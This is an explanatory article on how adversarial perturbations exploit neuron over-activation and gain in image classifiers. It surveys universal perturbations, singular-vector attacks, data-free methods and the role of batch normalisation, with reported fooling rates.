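# Neuron Over-Activation and Saturation as a Mechanism of Adversarial Vulnerability

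## Neurons, activations and adversarial perturbations

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple computing units called neurons. A small, deliberate change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, can make a trained network answer wrongly even when a person would hardly notice the change. Some perturbations make neurons produce much higher values than they do on ordinary inputs, an effect called over-activation, over-firing or hyper-activation. Attackers have designed perturbations to exploit this effect, and defenders have tried to detect or limit it, but researchers disagree about how much of neural networks' vulnerability it explains.

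Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and most of those experiments use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes with a validation set of 50,000 images. (Papers also refer to it as ILSVRC, after the competition that used it.)

### Neurons, layers and channels

A neuron receives a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ. It multiplies each one by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation:

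u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A nonlinear function φ then converts u into the activation, a = φ(u), which is the neuron's output. Training changes the weights and biases but not φ. Without the nonlinearity, a network with any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Two choices of φ matter most here. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, so a = max(0, u). The sigmoid, a = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), maps every pre-activation to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a neuron with inputs 2, 1 and 3, weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and a bias of 0.1 has a pre-activation of 1 − 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Its activation is 0.7 with a ReLU and about 0.67 with a sigmoid. If a change in the input raises the pre-activation to 7, the ReLU neuron outputs 7, ten times as much as before, while the sigmoid neuron outputs only 0.999. The output of a ReLU has no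 upper bound, and the standard image classifiers use ReLUs.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. In a convolutional network, the usual design for the image classifiers in this research, each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the previous layer, and the same set of weights (a filter) applies at every position. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, or feature map, which is a grid of activations showing where the filter's pattern occurs in the image and how strongly. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, takes in 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Its last layer outputs a score for every class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

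### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An attacker who wants to build a perturbation usually starts from a gradient. During training, a loss function J measures how far the network's output lies from the correct label, and the gradient of J with respect to the weights gives the direction in which to adjust them. The attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step:

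η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and η the perturbation. Each pixel value with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, a stronger related method, takes many smaller steps and brings the perturbation back within the permitted size after each one. Attacks can be untargeted, aiming for any wrong answer, or targeted, aiming for one the attacker has chosen.

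The permitted size of a perturbation must be defined, since a large enough change would alter any label. Most work on over-activation uses the max-norm, written ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change that the perturbation δ makes to any pixel value. A typical limit is 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) put the resulting range, from −10 to +10, at less than 8% of the range of the data. Papers that scale pixels from 0 to 1 give the same limit as 10/255, or about 0.04.

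The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the perturbation. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the network's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker starts with no knowledge of the architecture or training data and can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Such an attacker can compute the perturbation on a different network, called the surrogate, and try it on the target. If it works there, the perturbation transfers. Many papers on universal perturbations use "black-box" loosely for any test of transfer, even when both networks were trained on the same dataset.

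### Universal perturbations

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single fixed perturbation can change the predicted label for most images. They call a perturbation v universal if its norm is at most ξ and adding it to a randomly drawn image changes the predicted label with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the failure rate the attacker accepts, not a perturbation.

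Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time. For each image whose label the current v doesn't change, it computes the smallest addition to v that would move the perturbed image across the network's decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label switches. It adds this to v and, if v is now too large, projects it back to the size limit. It repeats its passes through the set until the share of changed labels reaches the target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images, about ten per class, but on a network called GoogLeNet, a v computed from only 500 images changed the labels of more than 30% of images the algorithm had never processed.

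That share of changed labels is the fooling rate. It means little without a comparison, and Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, provided one by adding random noise, drawn uniformly between −10 and +10, to images for the same six networks. The table compares their noise results with the fooling rates Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured. All the figures are for ImageNet classifiers at a limit of 10.

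| Network attacked | Perturbation computed on that network | Perturbation computed on VGG-19 | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% | 12.9% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% | 12.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% | 10.3% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% | 8.6% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% | 9.0% |

Uniform noise is a slightly weak comparison because its typical pixel change is about 5.8 (the root mean square), whereas a perturbation with most of its pixels at the limit comes close to 10. But the gap remains when both have the same overall size, so the perturbation's direction accounts for nearly all of its effect. On CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a universal perturbation with random vectors of the same Euclidean norm (2,000, against about 50,000 for an average image) and got fooling rates of 85% and 10%, respectively.

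The table also shows that patterns transfer between networks. A pattern computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on every other network tested, and changed the most on VGG-16, which has a closely related architecture. However, of the six networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19 produced the patterns that transferred best, with VGG-16 slightly ahead on average. Patterns computed on GoogLeNet or ResNet-152 mostly had fooling rates between 39% and 51% on other networks.

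The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack, whether or not the original prediction was correct. *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the universal evasion rate, the share of perturbed images whose predicted label differs from the true one. The ResNet50 in its experiments classifies 76.13% of clean validation images correctly, so a perturbation of zero would have a fooling rate of 0% and an evasion rate of almost 24%.

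Adversarial training, the obvious remedy, adds perturbed examples with their correct labels to the training data. NIST lists it among the few kinds of defence that have proved resilient, though it usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. A mild version did little against universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more passes over the data, adding one of ten precomputed universal perturbations to each image with probability 0.5. They then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network, and its fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the fooling rate was 80.0%.

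### Measuring over-activation

An activation of 0.65 is neither high nor low in itself. It becomes over-activation only against a baseline of what the same neuron or channel does on ordinary inputs. Co and colleagues make the comparison channel by channel. For each clean image they average the activations across a channel's grid (or take their standard deviation, to capture spread). Over many clean images these averages have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the z-score of a new input with channel average A is

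z = (A − μ)/σ

Suppose a channel's average activation on clean images has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If a perturbed image raises it to 0.65, then z = (0.65 − 0.40)/0.05 = 5, or five standard deviations above the clean mean. In a channel with a mean of 0.60 and the same standard deviation, 0.65 would be only one standard deviation above the mean.

ReLU activations cannot fall below zero and need not follow a bell curve, so the bell-curve estimate that a channel average will reach a z-score of 5 or more by chance in about one in 3.5 million images may not hold. Co and colleagues avoid assuming a bell curve. They average the highest z-scores in a layer and set the alarm threshold so that a chosen share of clean images exceeds it. They computed their baseline from 50,000 training images, 50 per class, and repeating the evaluation with ten different sets of images made no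 significant difference to detection.

Averaging over a channel saves a great deal of memory but can hide changes in individual neurons. In a channel of 14 × 14 neurons, a single neuron's activation would have to rise by 9.8 to raise the channel's average by 0.05, which is one standard deviation in the example. A perturbation that works through a few isolated neurons could therefore leave the average nearly normal.

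### Three meanings of "saturation"

The word "saturation" is a regular source of confusion, because papers on neighbouring subjects use it for quite different things.

Saturation, in its standard meaning, describes a neuron on a flat part of its activation function, where changing the input hardly changes the output. The slope of a sigmoid with output a is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a pre-activation of 0 and about 0.00005 at 10. Moving the pre-activation from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.23, while moving it from 10 to 11 raises it by about 0.00003. For this reason, some researchers have proposed saturated neurons as a protection against attack. But the same flatness gives gradient-based attacks little information, so a network can appear robust while harmful perturbations still exist, a problem called gradient masking. A ReLU is flat only below zero, where its output is zero.

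When Mopuri and Garg propose "over-saturating the features" of a network, they mean searching for a perturbation that produces large average activations, measured after the ReLU. A strongly firing ReLU is not saturated in the standard sense, because its slope is 1 and it passes on any further increase in full. The 2018 paper by Mopuri and colleagues uses the clearer term "over-fire" for the same idea.

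That later paper uses "saturation" only for the pixels of the perturbation, not for neurons. As the search proceeds, more and more pixels reach the limit of +10 or −10, and any update that would push them further has no effect. When the share of pixels at the limit has almost stopped growing, the algorithm halves the whole perturbation, to a range of −5 to +5, and continues the search. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) defines the saturation rate as the share of pixels at the limit, but the algorithm it cites tests how fast that share is rising.

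### A route for attacks, or the reason they exist?

Research on over-activation contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The weaker claim is that over-activation is one way attacks succeed, and the stronger is that it explains why networks are vulnerable in the first place.

The weaker claim is plausible for universal perturbations. A single pattern has to change the network's answer on thousands of unrelated images, so Co and colleagues expect it to produce activations large enough to affect the output whatever the image contains. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a correlation analysis consistent with this, in which the perturbation dominated the network's prediction and the images behaved like noise added to it. High z-scores on attacked images would support the weaker claim but not settle it, since high activations could accompany the wrong answer without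 causing it. Interventions give stronger evidence. One is to build a perturbation solely to make neurons fire and check whether it changes more labels than noise of the same size does. Another is to return the activations of an attacked image to their usual levels and check whether the original label comes back.

The stronger claim needs much more evidence. Over-activation would have to appear in successful attacks that were not designed to cause it, including attacks on single images. Networks that resist attack should show less of it. Limiting activations should also remove the vulnerability, even under an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence. This last condition is hard to meet, and NIST describes a history of published defences that did well in weak tests but failed against stronger attacks.

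An attack can succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The fast gradient sign method is an example. Its inventors argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and they took the success of such a simple method as evidence. A ReLU network is made up of many linear pieces, so if the argument is right, an image and its perturbed version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the two lie on different pieces, and that the network is markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Similarly, an attack that succeeds by raising activations does not by itself show that over-activation is what makes networks vulnerable.

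There are other explanations for adversarial vulnerability besides over-activation. NIST mentions the possibility that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that do not match human perception. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues favour an explanation based on the geometry of the decision boundary. For CaffeNet, they computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images, which gives the direction perpendicular to the nearest part of the boundary, and found that most of these directions lie close to a small subspace of the input space. A random vector with norm 2,000 from a 100-dimensional version of that subspace fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector. This result supports their explanation, but 38% is well below the 85% that their algorithm achieved, and they claim only that the subspace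 is part of the reason. Their explanation is also compatible with over-activation, because the directions that cross many boundaries at once might be the ones that make many neurons fire. Testing this would require measuring both on the same network.

Evidence about universal perturbations may not apply to attacks on single images. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that targeted universal perturbations make less use of non-robust features than ordinary targeted ones do. The argument for large activations is also weaker when the attacker has only one image to perturb, because that image may already lie close to a decision boundary. A modest, well-aimed change in a few neurons could then be enough to move it across.

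## How a small input change grows into a large activation

### One neuron

Take a neuron with pre-activation u = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. An attacker changes each input xᵢ by an amount δᵢ, and no δᵢ may exceed e in size. The bias cancels out, so the pre-activation changes by

Δu = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Each term is largest when δᵢ has the full size e and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals e|wᵢ|. The largest possible rise is therefore

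Δu = e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Reversing every sign gives the largest possible fall.

Suppose the neuron has 1,000 inputs, weights of +0.05 or −0.05, and e = 0.03. Each input contributes 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, but together the inputs add 1.5. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0015 × √1,000, or about 0.047, so the aligned change is about 32 times the typical random one. For weights of equal size, this ratio is √n. It is about 5 for a filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours (27 inputs), and about 388 for a neuron connected to all 150,528 inputs of ResNet50.

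If the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the neuron's pre-activation has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.58. Changing each input by 3% of its standard deviation therefore moves the pre-activation by 1.5, which is almost one standard deviation. This is well short of the five standard deviations in the earlier example of over-activation, and any further growth has to come from later layers.

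The effect also depends on the neuron's starting pre-activation. If the input change adds 1.5, a ReLU neuron that starts at 0.2 goes to 1.7 and passes on the whole increase, while one that starts at −2 goes to −0.5 and outputs zero before and after.

### Many neurons and many layers

Each neuron in a layer has its own weights, so an attacker can't match the signs of every neuron's weights with a single input change. The best compromise depends on the measure of the combined effect, which is usually the Euclidean norm, ‖·‖. If W is the layer's weight matrix, with one row per neuron, the layer's gain in a direction v is ‖Wv‖/‖v‖.

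Every matrix maps a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … (its right singular vectors) to perpendicular output directions, scaling them by factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … (its singular values). The largest gain is σ₁, also called the spectral norm, and it applies to perturbations along v₁.

The same analysis works for a whole network if the perturbation is small. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in output i per unit change in input j, so that f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ J(x)δ. For a ReLU network with L layers of weights,

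J(x) = W_L · D_{L−1}(x) · W_{L−1} · … · D₁(x) · W₁

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is active on input x and a 0 for every other neuron. These ones and zeros act as gates that depend on the input, so the gain and the direction of largest gain differ from image to image even though the weights stay the same.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* includes a network small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars), and its two neurons output ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3) and ReLU(2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3). Consider a 20-year-old who earns 30 and whose income rises steadily to 50 at age 30. At first only the second neuron is active, and the largest gain, worked out from the weights, is 2.39. At age 23⅓ the first neuron switches on and the largest gain rises to 3.09. At 26⅔ the second neuron switches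 off and it falls to 1.97. The direction of the input change matters even more here than which neurons are active. While both are active, the gain along the person's path is only 0.30, because that path is nearly perpendicular to the direction of largest gain.

Switching off a neuron removes a row from its layer's matrix. This can't raise the layer's own gain, but it can raise the network's, because neurons sometimes cancel each other. Suppose two neurons receive the same input with weights 1 and −1, and a third adds their outputs. While both are active, the sum doesn't respond to the input. If either switches off, the sum changes by one unit for every unit of input.

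A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart than they already were, so the gain of the whole network cannot exceed the product of the layers' spectral norms:

gain ≤ σ₁(W₁) × σ₁(W₂) × … × σ₁(W_L)

The right-hand side is also an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over any pair of inputs, but it is often very loose. For example, if one layer multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer has a gain of 3 and the bound is 9, yet both inputs come out multiplied by 1.5. After five such pairs, the true gain is 7.6 and the bound is 59,049. The network can reach the bound only if each layer's output grows most in the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive, and the gates along the way let the signal through.

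### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attribute adversarial vulnerability to the way a neuron adds up many small input changes. If a neuron has n inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m, changing each input by e in the direction of its weight's sign adds e × m × n to the pre-activation. This total grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays the same. Goodfellow et al. argue that this is enough to make a linear classifier vulnerable, and that deep networks share the weakness because designers choose ReLUs and similar units for their nearly linear behaviour, which makes training easier. They add that even sigmoid networks usually operate away from the flat parts of the curve, where the slope, and therefore the gain, would be low.

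"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports its simplest test on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging change within a given per-pixel limit. With a limit of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of digits perturbed by the same amount, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This limit is more than six times the 10/255 typical of ImageNet experiments, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white and remain legible after the change.

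The same paper gives good evidence that the direction of the change matters much more than its size. A maxout network trained on digits with random noise of ±e added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits. Training on digits perturbed by the fast gradient sign method brought the error rate down to 17.9%. On the linear account, different networks may make the same mistakes because they have all learned something close to the same linear classifier. When the maxout network and a linear classifier were both wrong about a perturbed digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

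Large activations do not always make a network more vulnerable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also trained networks against perturbations added to the hidden layers instead of the image. Networks with unbounded units learned to produce very large activations, which protected them in a rather trivial way by making a perturbation of fixed size small in comparison.

The main objection is that real networks aren't linear over the distance an attack covers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that an image and its perturbed version lie on different linear pieces. The explanation could still hold if the pieces had roughly the same slope, so the study compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients on the pieces along the way. The average error was more than 250%. Networks trained to resist attack also had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in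 input. This makes them more linear than ordinary networks, which fits poorly with the theory that too much linearity causes vulnerability.

The fast gradient sign method can still work because it uses only the signs of the gradient. It can raise the loss as long as enough of those signs remain correct for the pixels that matter.

A larger n need not make the perturbation larger relative to the neuron's response to the clean image, because adding inputs can increase both. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested the effect of input size by enlarging MNIST images. For a network with two hidden layers, accuracy under attack at e = 0.1 fell from 66.7% to 47.6% as the images went from 28 to 84 pixels wide. When they trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, tuned for each image size, accuracy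 under attack was 87.9% at widths of both 56 and 84, and accuracy on clean images was only about one percentage point lower than before. This result fits the single-neuron formula well, because the rise depends on the sum of the absolute weights, and n matters only if that sum grows with it. The experiment is therefore evidence against high dimension as an unavoidable cause of vulnerability, but gain remains a plausible cause.

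### Perturbations from singular vectors

The fast gradient sign method needs a label and a loss. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, dispensed with both and aimed at a hidden layer. They reasoned that a perturbation which greatly disturbs one layer will probably change the answer further on. To make it universal, they looked for a single ε that produces large changes across a whole batch of images x₁, x₂, …:

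maximise Σⱼ ‖Jᵢ(xⱼ)ε‖_q^q, with ‖ε‖∞ = 10

Jᵢ(xⱼ) is the Jacobian of hidden layer i at image xⱼ. The q-norm raises the size of each neuron's change to the power q and adds up the results, so a high q gives most of the weight to the neurons that change most. Khrulkov and Oseledets mainly used q = 10.

They solved the problem with a version of the power method, a standard procedure for finding leading singular vectors. It starts from an arbitrary pattern and repeats four steps:

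1. Multiply the pattern by the Jacobians to obtain the change in every neuron.
2. Raise the size of each change to the power q − 1 and keep its sign.
3. Multiply by the transposed Jacobians to carry the result back to the pixels.
4. Replace each pixel value by its sign.

After scaling, the pixels of the final pattern are +10 or −10, much as in the best attack on a single neuron. Storing the stacked Jacobians for 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes, so the program computes the products without forming the matrix.

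The singular-vector method needs very few images. With 64 images, its best perturbations had fooling rates of 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet50, measured on the ImageNet validation set. On VGG-19, 16 images gave 56%, and a perturbation computed from 32 images in about a minute reached roughly 60%. When Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the original universal-perturbation algorithm on 128 images, it took about ten minutes and reached roughly 20%. The original algorithm does better when it has thousands of images, so the advantage of the singular-vector method is that it needs less data.

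If gain were the whole story, the layers with the largest singular values would yield the most effective perturbations. They don't:

| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
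| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

The layer with the smallest singular value gave the best perturbation in both networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets see a rough correspondence between singular values and fooling rate across networks, since ResNet50 has much smaller singular values than the VGG networks and was harder to fool. But VGG-16 has larger singular values than VGG-19 in all four layers of the table, and its best fooling rate is lower. Raw singular values are also hard to compare, because a layer whose ordinary activations run into the hundreds can have a huge gain without being disturbed much relative to its normal range.

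The norm counts a fall in a neuron's output as much as a rise, so a large gain does not always mean over-activation. In the linear approximation, ε and −ε are equally good solutions. The ReLU breaks this symmetry when the disturbance is large, because an activation of 0.5 can fall by at most 0.5 but can rise without limit. For the pooling layer in VGG-19, the fooling rate rose with q until q was about 5, where it was close to 63%, which hints that concentrated changes do more damage than evenly spread ones. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later adapted the approach to perturbations that alter only some of the pixels.

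### IntriUAP: singular vectors without images

A Jacobian depends on the image, so Khrulkov and Oseledets still needed a few images. In *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, Yan and Tian (2025) use only the network's weights. Their method, IntriUAP, assumes that a network consists of linear layers and nonlinear layers, and that the nonlinear layers, such as ReLUs and max-pooling, have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They place AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet in this class.

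Since the nonlinear layers cannot amplify a disturbance, Yan and Tian look for the amplification in the linear ones. For each linear layer Wₖ they compute vₖ, the input direction that the layer stretches most. They then follow the perturbation ξ through the layers, starting with δ₁ = ξ and continuing with δₖ₊₁ = Wₖδₖ, and search for the ξ that maximises

Σₖ |⟨δₖ, vₖ⟩|

The brackets denote the inner product, which can be large because δₖ points along vₖ or because δₖ is itself large, so the objective favors growth as well as alignment. In earlier measurements by Mopuri and colleagues, the disturbance from their own perturbations also grew with depth. After each step of the search, the program clips every pixel to between −10 and +10.

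The table gives fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set, including rates for attackers who can read only the first part of the network. GD-UAP, the 2018 method of Mopuri and colleagues, over-activates neurons. Cos-UAP is another data-free method. All the figures come from Yan and Tian.

| Network | IntriUAP, all layers | IntriUAP, first half | IntriUAP, first quarter | GD-UAP | Cos-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
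| AlexNet | 94.0% | 90.0% | 81.4% | 87.0% | 91.1% |
| VGG-16 | 93.4% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 63.1% | 89.5% |
| VGG-19 | 92.3% | 78.6% | 73.5% | 64.7% | 86.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 71.4% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.5% | – | – | 37.3% | 65.4% |

The results for AlexNet and the VGG networks are close to what the best methods achieve with real training images (92% to 98% across the five networks). GoogLeNet is the exception, with a fooling rate 27 points below Cos-UAP's. This may be partly because its layers run in parallel branches, whereas the objective treats the network as a single chain. When the attack has access to only half of the linear layers, its success rate falls by 26 points on VGG-16 and 14 on VGG-19. Yan and Tian summarize the loss as only 4%, which holds for AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

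The theory behind the method is weaker than its results. Yan and Tian prove the product bound from above and infer that the linear layers dominate a network's vulnerability, but the bound doesn't show how close a real perturbation comes to reaching it. Their recursion also leaves out the ReLU gates, which control how much of each disturbance reaches the next layer. As written, it doesn't depend on the background image, because subtracting the clean output from the perturbed one cancels the image. Yet the fooling rate on VGG-16 was 93.4% when the procedure started from values with the typical mean and range of ImageNet images, 86.0% with Gaussian noise and 80.4% with uniform noise. Either the gates affect the result in practice or the search finds different perturbations from different starting points.

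### Does batch normalisation raise the gain?

Batch normalisation, a standard component, rescales the pre-activations in each channel. During training it subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift. After training, it uses fixed averages instead of the batch statistics. The layer then multiplies any change in the channel by γ/√(s² + c), where s² is the stored variance and c is a small constant. If γ is 1 and the channel normally has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the layer makes a change about 10 times larger.

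Batch normalisation can undo attempts to reduce gain elsewhere in the network. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that the more tightly one clips the spectral norm of a convolutional layer, the larger the spectral norm of the batch normalisation after it becomes. The product of the two norms is also only an upper bound on their combined gain, so the study recommends clipping the two layers as a single unit.

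Galloway and colleagues trained networks with and without batch normalisation and attacked both with projected gradient descent. The networks with batch normalisation were usually slightly more accurate on clean images but always less accurate under this attack. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found the same pattern. In each pair of figures separated by a slash in the table, the first is for the network without batch normalisation. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

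| Study | Dataset and network | Attack limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | SVHN, VGG8 | 0.03 per pixel, scale −1 to 1 | 92.6% / 94.5% | 27.1% / 10% |
| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 0.03 per pixel, scale −2 to 2 | 87.9% / 88.7% | 52.9% / 35.7% |
| Galloway and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG-16 (correct label in top five) | 0.01 per pixel, scale −2 to 2 | 90.4% / 91.5% | 32.8% / 22.0% |
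| Benz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Euclidean norm 0.25 | 92.2% / 95.6% | 29.2% / 9.2% |
| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet50 | Euclidean norm 0.25 | 71.6% / 76.5% | 28.0% / 19.5% |

Galloway and colleagues ran only 20 steps of the attack and say they did not intend a formal security evaluation. Still, the two groups agree on the direction of the effect and disagree mostly about its cause.

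Galloway and colleagues connect their results to a mathematical analysis of untrained networks, which found that batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth. But their experiments show that the vulnerability doesn't require depth. In the small MNIST network, batch normalisation in a single hidden layer cut accuracy under attack from 66.7% to 22.9% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. They also suggest a different mechanism, in which normalisation discards information about how far apart the inputs were.

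Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that exponential growth is possible even when no weight matrix amplifies its input. Their networks have no ReLUs, and the weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector. The proof compares two almost identical batches. In one, some features are exact combinations of others, and in the other, a tiny deviation breaks that relationship. Each normalisation can enlarge the deviation relative to everything else, and with suitably chosen weights the two batches end up far apart. The product bound doesn't rule this out, because dividing by a batch's own statistics doesn't have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

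However, the theorem covers what some choice of weights can do, and we can infer little from it about the weights that training usually finds. It also assumes that the layer normalises by the current batch. An ordinary classifier uses fixed statistics once training is over, so its batch normalisation is a linear layer and the product bound applies again. Still, Soleymani and colleagues report experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which noise that added new directions to the input did much more damage than equally strong noise along its existing directions.

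Benz and colleagues prefer the explanation that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to learn non-robust features, which improve clean accuracy but fail under small perturbations. They found that three other kinds of normalisation also lowered accuracy under attack in all seven combinations of network and dataset they tested. They also compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly perturbed copy. The two gradients were less alike in networks with batch normalisation, which means these networks were less linear locally. Because they were also easier to attack, this is further evidence against the linear explanation. Under adversarial training, batch normalisation had only a limited effect on how alike the gradients were.

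*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the extra vulnerability to the layer's fixed statistics. Attacked images shift the distribution of values entering the layer, so the averages stored during training no longer fit. The study reports that the extra vulnerability disappears when the layer uses statistics from the batch under test. Fixed statistics can't be the whole explanation, because layer normalisation, one of the alternatives Benz and colleagues tried, computes its statistics from each input and stores none, yet it reduced the accuracy of ResNet50 under attack on CIFAR-10 from 29.2% to 7.2%.

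Learned features and the gain applied to them may both be involved. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and adversarially trained only the scales and shifts in their batch-normalisation layers. This gave the networks some robustness. Doing the same with random, untrained features in the other layers gave no meaningful robustness, so rescaling channels can help only if the network already has useful features.

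## Perturbations built to make many layers fire

Singular-vector attacks treat a fall in a neuron's output the same as a rise, so a more direct test of over-activation is to build a perturbation purely to make neurons fire and then count the labels it changes. Mopuri and Garg did this in 2017 with Fast Feature Fool, and a year later Mopuri and colleagues developed it into GD-UAP, a "generalizable data-free" universal perturbation. Both methods use the weights of a trained network but don't need its training images or labels.

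### Fast Feature Fool

The search starts from random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between −10 and +10. The program feeds this noise into the network by itself, with no photograph underneath, and takes the mean activation of each convolutional layer after the ReLU. It then adjusts the pixels to minimise

Loss = −log(m₁(δ) × m₂(δ) × … × m_K(δ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10

where mᵢ(δ) is the mean activation of layer i when the input is δ alone, and K is the number of layers included. Because of the minus sign, a lower loss means a larger product. The logarithm doesn't change which δ is best, but it turns the product into a sum and spares the program from handling values close to zero.

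In each round, the program takes a gradient step that lowers the loss, then clips any pixel value beyond ±10. Pixels at the limit leave little room for further changes, so Fast Feature Fool shrinks the perturbation to a range of −5 to +5 every 300 rounds. GD-UAP replaces this fixed schedule with the pixel-saturation check described earlier, because the schedule can shrink the perturbation before it has filled its range again.

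Mopuri and Garg found that multiplying the layers' activations gave stronger perturbations than adding them. Two layers are enough to see why. Suppose the measure of firing (the mean activation here, or the norm in GD-UAP) is 10 in one layer and 1,000 in the other, and consider two possible changes to the perturbation:

| | Small layer | Large layer | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10,000 |
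| Large layer gains 5%, small layer halves | 5 | 1,050 | 1,055 | 5,250 |
| Small layer doubles, large layer loses 5% | 20 | 950 | 970 | 19,000 |

A search that maximised the sum would accept the first change and reject the second, while one that maximised the product would do the opposite. The product depends on percentage changes, so one extra unit of firing counts 100 times as much in the small layer as in the large one. The product can rise even when one layer fires less, as in the last row of the table, where the large layer has lost 5%. Mopuri and Garg's explanation of their result, that the product forces activations to rise in all layers, therefore isn't quite right. But the search can't leave any layer silent, because that would make the whole product zero.

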